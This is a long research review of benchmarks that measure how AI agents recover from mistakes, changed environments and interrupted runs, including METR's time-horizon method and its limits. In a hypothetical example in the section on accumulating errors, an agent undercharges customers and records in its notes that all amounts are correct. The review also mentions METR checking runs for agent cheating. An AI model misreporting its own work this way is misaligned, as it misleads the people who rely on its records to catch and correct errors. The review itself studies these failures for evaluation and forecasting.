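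*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 165 web tasks in which the user changes the request partway through, by default at 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run. The user sends a message that adds a requirement, corrects the request or withdraws part of it. In a matched run, the agent never gets the message but is still scored against the final request. When the change was an added requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 91 of the 165 runs with the message and 22 of the 165 without it. With the message, it completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions of receiving it and 55% within thirty.

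The matched runs show that the agents used the new information, since they rarely succeeded without it. To measure how much harm the interruption did, Zou and colleagues would also need runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues) measures how long an agent takes to recover after a user changes goals mid-conversation, much like the settling time of self-adaptive software. In airline booking tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes and a Gemini model from 48.6%. In retail tasks, nearly all tool calls had valid inputs but more than 80% were redundant, so an agent can follow a new goal correctly and still waste most of its tool calls.

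A forecaster shouldn't average results like these with results on changed environments. An agent could be excellent at following corrections and still fail to notice that a website works differently. In an overnight job with no user to point out the change, the agent has to notice it itself.

### Changing a rule the agent has already used

To measure adaptation within a run, a test needs an agent that has used the old method successfully, a change that comes later without an announcement, and a control without the change. Few of these experiments have all three:

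| Test | Old method worked earlier in the run | How the agent can find out | Control without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-shifting test, Ye | Yes | Its calls fail | Yes |
| StressWeb's double click, Bai and colleagues | No | Clicks don't open anything; one version has a notice | Yes |
| WebEvolve, Ge and colleagues | No | The page looks or works differently | Only other versions of the site |
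| Grid game, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | Sometimes | Actions have different results; a log announces some shifts | Not in the main experiment |
| Gaia2's adaptability tasks, Froger and colleagues | Not necessarily | A message or other event arrives | No |
| Interrupted web tasks, Zou and colleagues | Not necessarily | The user says so | Yes, without the new message |

Only Ye's test meets all three conditions. Several 2026 models kept using tools that had stopped working, while the stronger ones usually found the new tools but often kept calling the old ones too. The old tools in this test return a failure, which gives the agent a reason to look for something else. A silent change, such as the payment service's switch from dollars to cents, would be harder to notice, and none of these experiments tests one mid-run. The experiments also rarely measure the damage an agent does before it adapts,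 because most of them use lookups, games or simulated sites and score only whether the task succeeds.

A tester could use the renewal job to fill this gap by saving the session after renewal 13 and continuing it in four ways. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, the payment service starts reading amounts as cents, and the agent receives a message about the change. In the other two, the service makes the same change without a message, and it either rejects amounts in the old format or accepts them and charges a hundredth of the price.

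Comparing the unchanged run with the announced change would show whether the agent can follow the new rule at all. If it can, but fails when the service refuses the charge without explaining why, it has trouble working out what went wrong. If it handles the refusal but not the wrong charges, it has trouble noticing that something is wrong, and the number of customers it undercharges before noticing measures the harm caused by the delay.

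## Runs that begin from errors or build them up

In most of the experiments so far, the agent starts with clean files and a short history, and the tester adds one or a few problems. After hours of work, an agent also has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Suppose that by renewal 30 the agent has charged four customers a hundredth of the price, refunded one of them twice, and written in its notes that all amounts are correct. Both the company's records and the history the agent will rely on for its next decision are now wrong. Researchers can create this situation by starting an agent from the point where another run failed, or by giving it a project long enough for its own errors to accumulate.

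### Taking over a failed run

Letta, a company that develops long-running agents, built the benchmark in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. A weak model, GPT-4o mini, first attempts each task from a clean start, and Letta keeps only the failed runs. A different agent then attempts the same task in the environment that GPT-4o mini left behind, which may contain broken functions and misapplied edits. Depending on the version of the test, the new agent gets only this environment, or also gets either a summary or the full list of the earlier actions.

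Five models averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean-start score, 34.8%, but ranked third on Recovery-Bench. GPT-5 ranked first there, though it scored only 20.2% from a clean start. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving tasks.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret because removing the tasks GPT-4o mini solved makes the remaining set harder. Suppose the 26.3% covers all the tasks, and the five models can solve every task GPT-4o mini solved. If GPT-4o mini solved 17% of the tasks, the five models' clean average on the rest would already be 11.2%, and the inherited mess would explain none of the drop. If it solved 5%, that average would be 22.4%, and the mess would explain most of the drop. The ranking could also change if the models differ in which tasks they can solve. A fair comparison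 needs clean runs of exactly the tasks Letta kept.

This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the three versions. The models did worse when given a summary than when given only the environment, and worst when given the full list of actions, even though that list contains clues about what GPT-4o mini had broken. Hiding the history might therefore help on these tasks, but it wouldn't be safe in the renewal job, where the history may be the only record of which charges are in doubt.

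The 2025 Recovery-Bench scores are a poor guide to how well current agents would do. There appear to be no results for 2026 models, and clean scores have risen a great deal since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 87.64% on a later set of tasks in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Developers have also begun to train agents to continue from failed runs. *ReTerm* (2026) saves the files and history of failed terminal runs, has a stronger model continue from them, and uses suitable continuations as training examples.

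Taking over someone else's work can be hard even if nobody has made a mistake. Chen (2026), in *Take It From Here*, gave agents software projects with their full history and asked for further changes. Six combinations of model and harness delivered everything in 5% of cases on average. Even when the agents also received a correct statement of what the project now had to do, the figure was only 8%. A test of recovery therefore needs a control in which the agent takes over a run that was going well. *ContinuityBench* has a suitable design, which interrupts ordinary runs at chosen points and resumes them with no history, with a summary, or with a summary and the full list of actions.

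### How errors in the history cause new ones

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a simple task to study how earlier errors harm a model's later performance. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn it reads one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

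Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured how often it made the correct update on turn 100. They scored only that update, so a wrong total from an earlier turn did not count against the model. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which shows that length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is probable.

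Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect on turn 100 with a correct history, got worse as the errors increased. Models that reason before answering did much better. The Qwen3 reasoning models were about as accurate with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. They didn't need to, because the words themselves contained all the necessary information. A renewal agent that needs to know whom it has already charged can't ignore its history.

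Telling the models to check their previous total on every turn had mixed results, partly because the checks took up space in the context (the text the model can read) and sometimes contained new mistakes. Showing the models only the most recent turns worked better, but only because this task does not depend on older details.

To see whether the effect occurs in ordinary agent tasks, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of the failures on general assistant tasks, 33% in a simulated shop and 48% in a simulated household resembled self-conditioning. In the shop, for example, one agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because an agent can loop for other reasons.

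*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) followed up by measuring several parts of a long task separately. Adding blocks of text to the context hurt a running counter far more than it hurt the processing of each item. If renewal agents have the same weakness, they might handle each customer correctly but lose track of how many they have handled.

Newer agents can often recover from their own errors. In *LEAF* (2026), a test in which agents control robots, GPT-6 Astra completed 50% of 120 tasks on its first attempt, and 87% of those successes included an error that it repaired. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports an average success rate of 85.7% for robot runs without a failed action, 72.0% for those with one or two, and 48.5% for those with three or more. Harder tasks and longer runs may explain some or all of this decline. In two of the 12 benchmarks, every run also had at least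 one failed action, so the three averages do not cover the same tasks.

### The same work alone and inside a project

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) lets errors arise naturally in 32 everyday projects from people with diverse backgrounds. The agents work in a simulated world with 70 web applications and 194 services, and a project can take thousands of steps. Later stages depend on decisions, numbers and files from earlier ones. The test checks the final state of the environment and the agent's files against an average of 195 criteria per project.

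The strongest model completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness finished a whole project, but this adds little information beyond the subtask scores. If a project had only five subtasks and the agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each, it would finish fewer than 1% of projects, so the most likely result for 32 projects would be that it finished none.

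In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) found a similar gap among much more successful agents, which built web products through a series of feature requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their products passed every plan. Products had an average of 32 plans, so if failures were independent, a 98% pass rate would leave only 52% of products flawless (0.98³²). The failures must therefore have been somewhat clustered. Across three releases of one model family, the share of flawless products rose from 3% to 53% on the public part of the test, so a score of zero on whole projects can rise quickly.

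The more informative result in HandsOffBench comes from some subtasks that agents attempted both alone and inside a complete project. Chua scored both versions by the same criteria, and agents did substantially worse inside the project. Because the work was the same, something about doing it inside a project made the agents do worse. Most comparisons of short and long tasks can't support that conclusion, because the long tasks may contain harder work.

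Poor recovery is one possible cause. Suppose a renewal project begins with a new price list and ends with invoices. If the agent enters a wrong price and never corrects it, the invoices will be wrong even if the agent writes them perfectly. But the agent might also run out of steps before reaching the invoices, or stop early because it thinks it has finished. It might write correct invoices and later overwrite them, which would count as a failure because the test checks the final state. The long history could lower its accuracy without any earlier mistake, as in Zhao's chains of calculations. The harness might have shortened that history and dropped the customer's discount. The agent may also have to find information during the project that it would have received at the start of a separate subtask.

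A tester could separate some of these causes by starting the invoice stage in four ways:

| | Records as the agent left them | Correct records |
|---|---|---|
| **Full history** | The ordinary project | Shows the effect of the history without the damaged records |
| **New history** | Shows the effect of the damaged records without the history | The subtask on its own |

If the agent were given correct records and the full history, the tester would have to tell it that someone had corrected the records. Otherwise the agent would find prices that differ from the ones it entered, which would be a new surprise.

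### Going back to an earlier state

A harness can also help the agent by restoring both its files and its history. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves a checkpoint of the agent's working folder and context each time the model makes a decision. The agent can list earlier checkpoints and return to one. Before it goes back, it writes a note about what went wrong, and the software adds the note to the restored context. Returning to a checkpoint doesn't undo payments, messages or other effects outside the folder.

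To test this, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, which has 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 related requirements each. The agent can submit its work repeatedly. After each unsuccessful submission, it learns the first requirement that it has not met, and the run ends in failure if five submissions in a row fail on the same one. The experiment compares four ways to continue after a rejection, with these average success rates over three runs:

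| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with a record of the earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on while another model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Carry on or return to a checkpoint (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library, generate a catalogue of images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. When it could only continue from where it was, it ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. Its damaged replacements did not match the originals. When it could only start over, it recovered the original files but lost its finished repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, it used the same wrong setting, but went back to the point before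 that mistake, kept the repairs and completed the task.

GPT-5.4's success rate was 62.2% when it carried on and 43.9% when its context was restored without the files, probably because it had lost its record of changes that were still in the files. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%, and restoring both without the note gave 51.2%.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had ended after five rejections on the same requirement and continued two identical copies of each. The agents that could only carry on completed 4 of the 50 tasks, while those that could go back completed 15. Because each pair began from the same files and history, this is better evidence about recovery than the difference between clean and inherited starts in Recovery-Bench. But carrying on had already failed repeatedly in all 50 runs, so the result does not apply to errors that an agent can easily repair.

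MettleBench also suits this method particularly well because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as deleting a database column. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the ability to go back raised successes only from 70 to 74 out of 89 tasks. In both tests, someone else tells the agent that its work is unacceptable, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on such outside checks to recognise when a run is stuck. Some mistakes trigger no such check, for example when an agent undercharges four customers overnight.

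### Does the score belong to the model or the harness?

Without AgentRewind, Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on 73.2% of MettleBench tasks and GPT-5.4 on 62.2%. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.8% with AgentRewind, and comparing that result with Qwen3.7-Max's 73.2% would make GPT-5.4 look like the better model at these tasks, although it did worse in the same harness.

The improvement depends on both the harness and the model. The software stores the checkpoints, but the model has to decide when to go back, choose the right checkpoint and write a useful note. The same software added 25.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 17.5 for GPT-5.4 mini. In two other harnesses, it added 23.2 and 15.8 points for GPT-5.4.

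Other systems take some of these decisions away from the agent. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) uses two separate detectors based on Qwen3.6-Plus, one to look for the error and one to look for the step where recovery should end. A good score could depend more on the detectors than on the agent's own model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) starts each subtask with a fresh context and checks the result separately before moving on. On 34 long computer tasks, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate from 20.0% to 34.3%. Fresh contexts may reduce self-conditioning, but the separate checks could also explain the gain.

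A harness may suit some models more than others, so testing every model in the same harness isn't enough to show which model is better. On the 2026 Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1% in the same harness, Terminus 2. In their own developers' harnesses, Gemini scored 66.3% and Claude scored 69.7%. Gemini's large lead disappeared, although Claude's lead is small enough to be chance.

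A company that plans to use a particular model and harness together needs a joint score for the two, including any undo function in the product it buys. To learn whether models themselves are getting better at recovery, testers should run successive models in several unchanged harnesses. A forecast has to allow for progress in both, since developers can improve a harness without waiting for a new model.

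### Finding the error that ruined the run

The mistakes in these tests are ones agents actually made, and they can build on each other as they would in real work, which a single injected fault can't reproduce. But when an agent fails after inheriting a broken environment, or after a thousand steps of its own, the tester can't tell from the score which mistake or surprise caused the failure.

*AndroidFlux* (2026) tests models that rate an agent's possible next actions in phone tasks. It finds the first error in a recorded run and restores the phone to that point. Of its 100 checkpoints, 72 are at such errors and 28 are at correct intermediate states, which serve as controls. Agents propose different next actions at each checkpoint, and the same group of agents then continues from each action to measure how often it leads to success from that starting point.

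However, the first error is not always the one that makes a run fail. A renewal agent might misspell a customer's name at step 10 and enter the wrong price at step 60. To find which error caused the failure, the tester would have to correct one error at a time and repeat the rest of the run, several times each to allow for chance. Ten errors with five repeats each would take 50 more long runs. The tester could still miss the cause if either of two errors was enough to make the run fail, because correcting one would leave the other in place.

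## What time-horizon and other capability tests capture and miss

Most capability tests record only whether a long run succeeded, because finding the error that made it fail can take dozens of repeats. METR's time horizon is based on such results. Better recovery should lengthen an agent's time horizon, but a longer horizon doesn't show that recovery improved or that the agent can handle surprises the test leaves out.

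### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of METR's original paper, tested agents on 170 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

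METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks in the same environment as the agents, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

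Agents then attempt each task about eight times in the paper and six in METR's more recent procedure. Each run either passes or fails. If a task gives a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. It then fits a logistic curve for each agent and reads the 50% horizon from it.

Recovery affects the human times as well as the agents' scores. If a contractor spends 20 minutes getting past a broken installation, those minutes count towards the task's length. If the contractor gives up, METR drops the attempt. On the largest set of longer tasks, 286 of about 460 human attempts succeeded and met METR's other conditions. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many had causes that don't apply to AI models, such as a pay scheme that rewarded people for moving on quickly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting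 for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

If each of the 40 renewals takes a person five minutes, the whole job takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. METR would still count it as a five-minute task done 40 times, not as a long task, because 40 people could do the renewals at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A three-hour horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent can get through a three-hour list of small jobs without losing track.

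### Models that outgrow the tasks

To measure a time horizon well, METR needs enough tasks that the agent usually completes and enough that it usually fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. The horizon's long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already describes the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve most of it.

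As a result, the estimates for the best models became very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. In the earlier worked example, surprises shortened the horizon by a factor of three, which would be too small to detect with such a wide interval. Choices in the analysis also matter more near saturation. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

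In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was using. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, followed in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

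The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. In one of the new tasks, they designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. An agent also needs judgement to decide whether an odd result matters when no program can check it, although a test of judgement is not a test of recovery.

### Did better recovery drive past progress?

Kwa and colleagues name the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons why horizons grew. Part of their evidence comes from reading 31 randomly chosen failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a model from 2023, and 32 by o1, from 2024. They gave each run one label:

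| Why the run failed | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Made a mistake in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Planned poorly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop from 12 to 2 is probably too large to be chance, even in such a small sample. The rise in early abandonment from 8 to 16 could more easily be chance. It may also reflect harder tasks, since o1 had already solved many of the easier ones.

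The table also makes the rise in early abandonment look larger than it was, because it counts only failed runs and o1 failed less often. On the largest set of longer tasks, GPT-4 1106 succeeded 30% of the time and o1 54%. If the labelled runs are typical of the failures there, GPT-4 1106 got stuck repeating itself in about 27 of every 100 runs and o1 in about 3, while early abandonment rose from about 18 to 23 of every 100.

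Some of the improvement may come from the harness. METR ran GPT-4 1106 in a simple harness that prompts the model for one command at a time. It used a different harness for o1, which had seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. In that harness, the model proposes six commands at each step, three of them without regard to its plan. It then scores all six, and the harness runs the highest-scoring one. Repeatedly prompting for alternatives should break some loops even if the model is no better at recognising them.

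The labels also depend on judgement. An agent that repeats a failing command ten times and then submits a nonsensical answer fits two of the categories. "Abandoned the task too early" includes agents that submitted a solution without checking it, some of which may have thought they had finished.

More fundamentally, a sample of failed runs can't give a recovery rate. If an agent gets past nine errors and fails on the tenth, the table shows only the tenth. If it gets past all ten, the run doesn't appear at all. Kwa and colleagues also describe individual recoveries from reading a wider set of runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, made the file worse over several edits, then rewrote it entirely. GPT-4 Turbo, on the same kind of task, never removed a misplaced backslash. These examples make it plausible that recovery contributed to the trend, but they don't show how much.

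The same reading found weaknesses that resemble those in the fault-injection tests. Agents typically guessed how to call an unfamiliar service and read its documentation only after an error. All the models often struggled to tell whether a solution was right when they couldn't easily check it. The agents therefore improved mainly at responding to visible failures, and the table is not evidence that they got better at noticing silent ones.

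### Tasks that stand still and forgive mistakes

Kwa and colleagues say that their tasks differ systematically from real work. The environments usually don't change much unless the agent changes them, and very few tasks penalize a single mistake. None involves other autonomous agents, and a program scores every result. By contrast, when an agent processes customer renewals, a customer may cancel during the run, and one duplicate charge makes the result wrong.

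METR had practical reasons for these choices. More people would fail punishing tasks, so METR would have to pay for more attempts to get human timings. METR also had people complete every task at least once to confirm it was possible. This is good practice for a capability test, but it means that stopping is never the right answer, so the time horizon can't show whether an agent recognises an impossible task.

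Success rates that are acceptable on tasks that tolerate mistakes can also be unacceptable for payments. According to a January 2026 note for METR, some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

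### What messier tasks show

To find out whether cleaner tasks were distorting the results, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent, and the number present became the task's score. The grouping here is by what each factor could mean for recovery:

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Changes and mistakes | The environment changes by itself; people could easily make an irreversible mistake; the agent can't easily reset the environment; it can't easily tell its own effects from other causes; an opponent exploits its weaknesses |
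| Finding things out | The agent has to gather information; the situation is unusual; the task provides no way to check the answer |
| Limits and timing | An important resource is limited; the agent has to coordinate things in real time |
| Goals and scoring | The task comes from real life; scoring is not purely automatic; part of the scoring is unstated; the result has to serve an implied purpose |
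| Changing itself | The agent has to modify itself or build itself a tool; it has to improve its own general performance |

The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. These figures may overestimate the effect, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time.

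Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success rate on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier half and the cleaner half. This is the best evidence in the paper that the gap between agents' performance on messy and clean work doesn't grow as they improve.

It is much weaker evidence about surprises. A task can score 4 because it comes from real life, requires research, has unstated scoring criteria and needs a person to judge the result, even if nothing unexpected happens. The total gives the same weight to that task as to one with a changing environment and irreversible mistakes. To learn about recovery, METR would have to compare the trend on tasks with those factors, but few of its tasks have a changing environment.

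A small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will confuse an agent. The original task was to find a fact in "the AR report" among a set of documents. Kwa and colleagues then replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the documents. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

The original version contained an accidental surprise, because the file's name used "ARA" instead of "AR". o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. When it didn't have a name to search for, it looked more widely. The rise could be chance, since there were about a hundred runs in total, but guessing after an empty search is a clear failure to recover. A pass-or-fail score would not distinguish this from a failure to understand the report.

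### Failures that METR fixes before scoring

Before the main test, METR tries each new model on a small, separate set of tasks, which it uses to choose a harness and make "any tweaks needed to address spurious failures". The main test has about a thousand runs, and METR often has to restart some because the infrastructure has broken or a task needs fixing. Reviewers then check whether the agent cheated and whether its budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) was large enough.

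Restarting these runs makes sense if the aim is to measure capability. A crashed server at METR doesn't show that a model can't debug a program, and it would be unfair to compare a model that ran during an outage with one that didn't. Restarting also removes some of the shared server problems that complicated Zhao's analysis of repeated runs.

But some of these failures may be the surprises that matter in real use. A broken test server may look the same to an agent as a broken payment service, since either can make a command hang or return an error. A company running an agent overnight may have no engineer available to restart it from a clean state. And if METR adjusts a harness so that a model stops failing on malformed replies, the time horizon no longer measures how the model would have handled them.

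The effect on the horizon depends on the share of runs METR restarts. Suppose it restarts 5% of runs at every task length, and all of them would otherwise have failed. For a curve with a steepness of 0.8, counting them as failures would shorten the 50% horizon by about 12%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. If the share were 20%, the horizon would shrink by 47%. The share probably rises with task length, because the infrastructure has more time to break during long runs.

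METR could keep its current method and still preserve information about recovery by recording why it restarted each run. If the machine running the agent failed, the agent had no chance to respond, so the run provides no evidence about recovery. If a download timed out while the agent was still working, METR could let the run continue and score it separately. Forecasters would then have one time horizon for working infrastructure and another for infrastructure that sometimes fails.

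### Do other agent tests measure recovery?

Other well-known tests, including Terminal-Bench, have similar gaps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, and WebArena tests them on working copies of several kinds of website. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's.

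| Test | Likely surprises | What identifies them | Separate score for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | The agent's own mistakes, unfamiliar software | Hand labels for a sample of failed runs | No |
| τ-bench | A customer adds a request or wants something the rules forbid | Reading the conversation | No; the final database has to be right |
| Terminal-Bench | Commands fail, software is missing, the agent breaks something | Reading the commands and their output | No; tests check the final state |
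| WebArena | Pages don't work as the agent expects, the agent clicks the wrong thing | Reading the actions | No, but some tasks are impossible, and the agent passes by saying so |
| Remote Labor Index | Instructions are unclear, files are hard to use | Reading the agent's run, if someone has kept it | No; the score depends on the finished work |

All of these tests probably contain surprises, and an agent that recovers well should score higher on them. But the scores combine recovery with everything else the task requires, so an agent that makes no mistakes gets the same pass as one that makes five and corrects them all. Researchers can modify existing tests to target recovery. Kara and colleagues injected network errors into WebArena, and Letta restarted Terminal-Bench tasks from failed runs.

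In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what goes wrong between agents and their environments. They collected 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 from five sets of tasks, including airline and retail customer service, file management and medical records. They divided each task into subtasks and recorded the first one the agent failed. To change a booking to the cheapest flight, for example, the agent has to look up the customer, find the reservation, compare the flights and make the change.

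Song and colleagues found six kinds of failure. An agent may not find all the information it needs, or it may be wrong about where it is, such as which folder it is in. It may also process a tool's output incorrectly, break a rule of the service, ignore a user instruction, or run out of steps or tokens. The first two kinds, which they call exploration failures, made up 27% to 30% of the failures, depending on the model.

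Song and colleagues then changed the environments without changing the models. The tools returned more of the surrounding information, reported state changes explicitly, and handled some calculations and rule checks. The environment also bundled calls that usually follow one another. On tasks not used to design the changes, average success improved by 6.7% to 12.5%, and the models cost 7.1% to 17.7% less to run.

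Even without injected faults, a capability score depends partly on the environment. An agent that gets lost in a file system may do well once every reply from the environment includes the current folder. This matters for forecasts because companies can also drive progress by making their services easier for agents to use. That doesn't help agents with services that nobody has adapted.

*Aegis* can't show how often agents recover, because Song and colleagues deliberately left out errors that the agent corrected without affecting the result. That suits their aim of finding why runs failed, but a study of recovery would need those errors to compare with the ones agents failed to correct. Song and colleagues also describe benchmarks that define an expected sequence of tool calls as well as a final state. A test that enforces the sequence could fail an agent for sensibly working around a broken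 tool.

### Is recovery already part of the trend?

Some forecasters may reasonably expect the time-horizon trend to include any progress agents make in recovery. Hardly anyone debugs a complex system for eight hours without making mistakes, so an agent that can't recover from its mistakes is unlikely to finish the task. The decline in repeated failed actions and the similar progress on messier and cleaner tasks both fit this view. If surprises had a constant effect, the forecast dates would be later, but the trend would not be slower.

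The opposing view is that recovery from outside changes is a separate bottleneck, which capability tests understate because their environments do not change on their own. The tests also consist mostly of tasks that a program can check, and developers can train models on such tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is harder to verify. ToolMaze's weak evidence that fault tolerance improves slowly with model size also fits this view.

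Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons are far longer than those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates of METR horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, either gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Naam also finds the gap is growing.

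This doesn't show that recovery is the bottleneck. Naam compared the companies' figures with METR horizons converted from scores on a general capability index, not with METR's own measurements. The companies' tasks may also be harder, depend on knowledge that the agent doesn't have, or have to satisfy a demanding colleague instead of a program. Horizons differ between kinds of work even without surprises. METR's January note puts them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models see poorly.

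For a long-range forecast, whether the gap between measured and real horizons stays the same matters more than its current size. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and project a horizon of one working month after 4.8 years. If every horizon is really half as long, that point is delayed by about seven months. If horizons take twice as long to double, it is delayed by 4.8 years.

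The best way to settle the dispute would be to run successive models on the same tasks with and without surprises, in an unchanged harness. Suppose the horizons without surprises are two, four and eight hours. These are two possible results with surprises:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without surprises | 120 minutes | 240 minutes | 480 minutes |
| With surprises, if recovery keeps pace | 40 minutes | 80 minutes | 160 minutes |
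| With surprises, if recovery falls behind | 40 minutes | 57 minutes | 80 minutes |

If recovery keeps pace with other capabilities, surprises shorten the horizon by a factor of three for every model, and forecasters can use a single correction. If recovery falls behind, the factor grows from three to six, and the horizon with surprises takes twice as long to double as the horizon without them. Testing only the first model couldn't show which is happening. Comparing the two conditions would also be more precise than measuring two separate horizons, because both use the same tasks and much of the error in the human times would cancel out.

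The surprises would have to occur about as often as in real work and continue throughout the run. One timeout per task would be a much lower fault rate for an eight-hour task than for a ten-minute one, so it would make long tasks look too easy. The tester should also use the human completion times from the clean tasks for both the clean and faulted versions. If people take longer when a tool breaks, using their slower times would make the faulted tasks count as longer and hide part of the agent's drop in performance.

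Researchers could get a first answer with less work by labelling the errors in trajectories that METR and others already have, the way Duan and colleagues did. If newer models have improved mostly by making fewer mistakes, and recover from about the same share of them as older models, the past trend is poor evidence that newer models will cope with a payment service that changes overnight.

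## Reports from agents in use

When people use agents for their own work, tools fail without a tester causing the failure, and an agent's mistakes can lose people real files and money. Outsiders rarely see the trajectories. The public evidence is mainly problems that users report online and statistics that AI companies compile about their own products and staff.

### Public reports on 50 systems

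In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence on how well the recovery features of agent software work in practice. The study covers 50 systems, including 12 open-source platforms for long-running agents taken from an earlier study. The other 38 are 26 harnesses for coding agents and 12 research prototypes, which came from 414 candidates found by searching GitHub, software registries, curated lists and research papers.

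For each system, the study grades the evidence for eight features, such as restoring a checkpoint or undoing the agent's changes. The lowest grade means no evidence, and the highest means that an identifiable person reported using the feature in a real run. Reports of real use also get a grade for the run's outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra graded all the systems separately, AI agents resolved the differences, and Hapuarachchi checked every final grade. In 35 cases, both models classified a report as real use but gave different outcome grades, so the outcome grades depend partly on judgement.

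There were 128 reports of real use, at most one for each feature of each system:

| Feature | Reports | Full recovery | Failure | Partial or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | 27 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Logs of the run | 25 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
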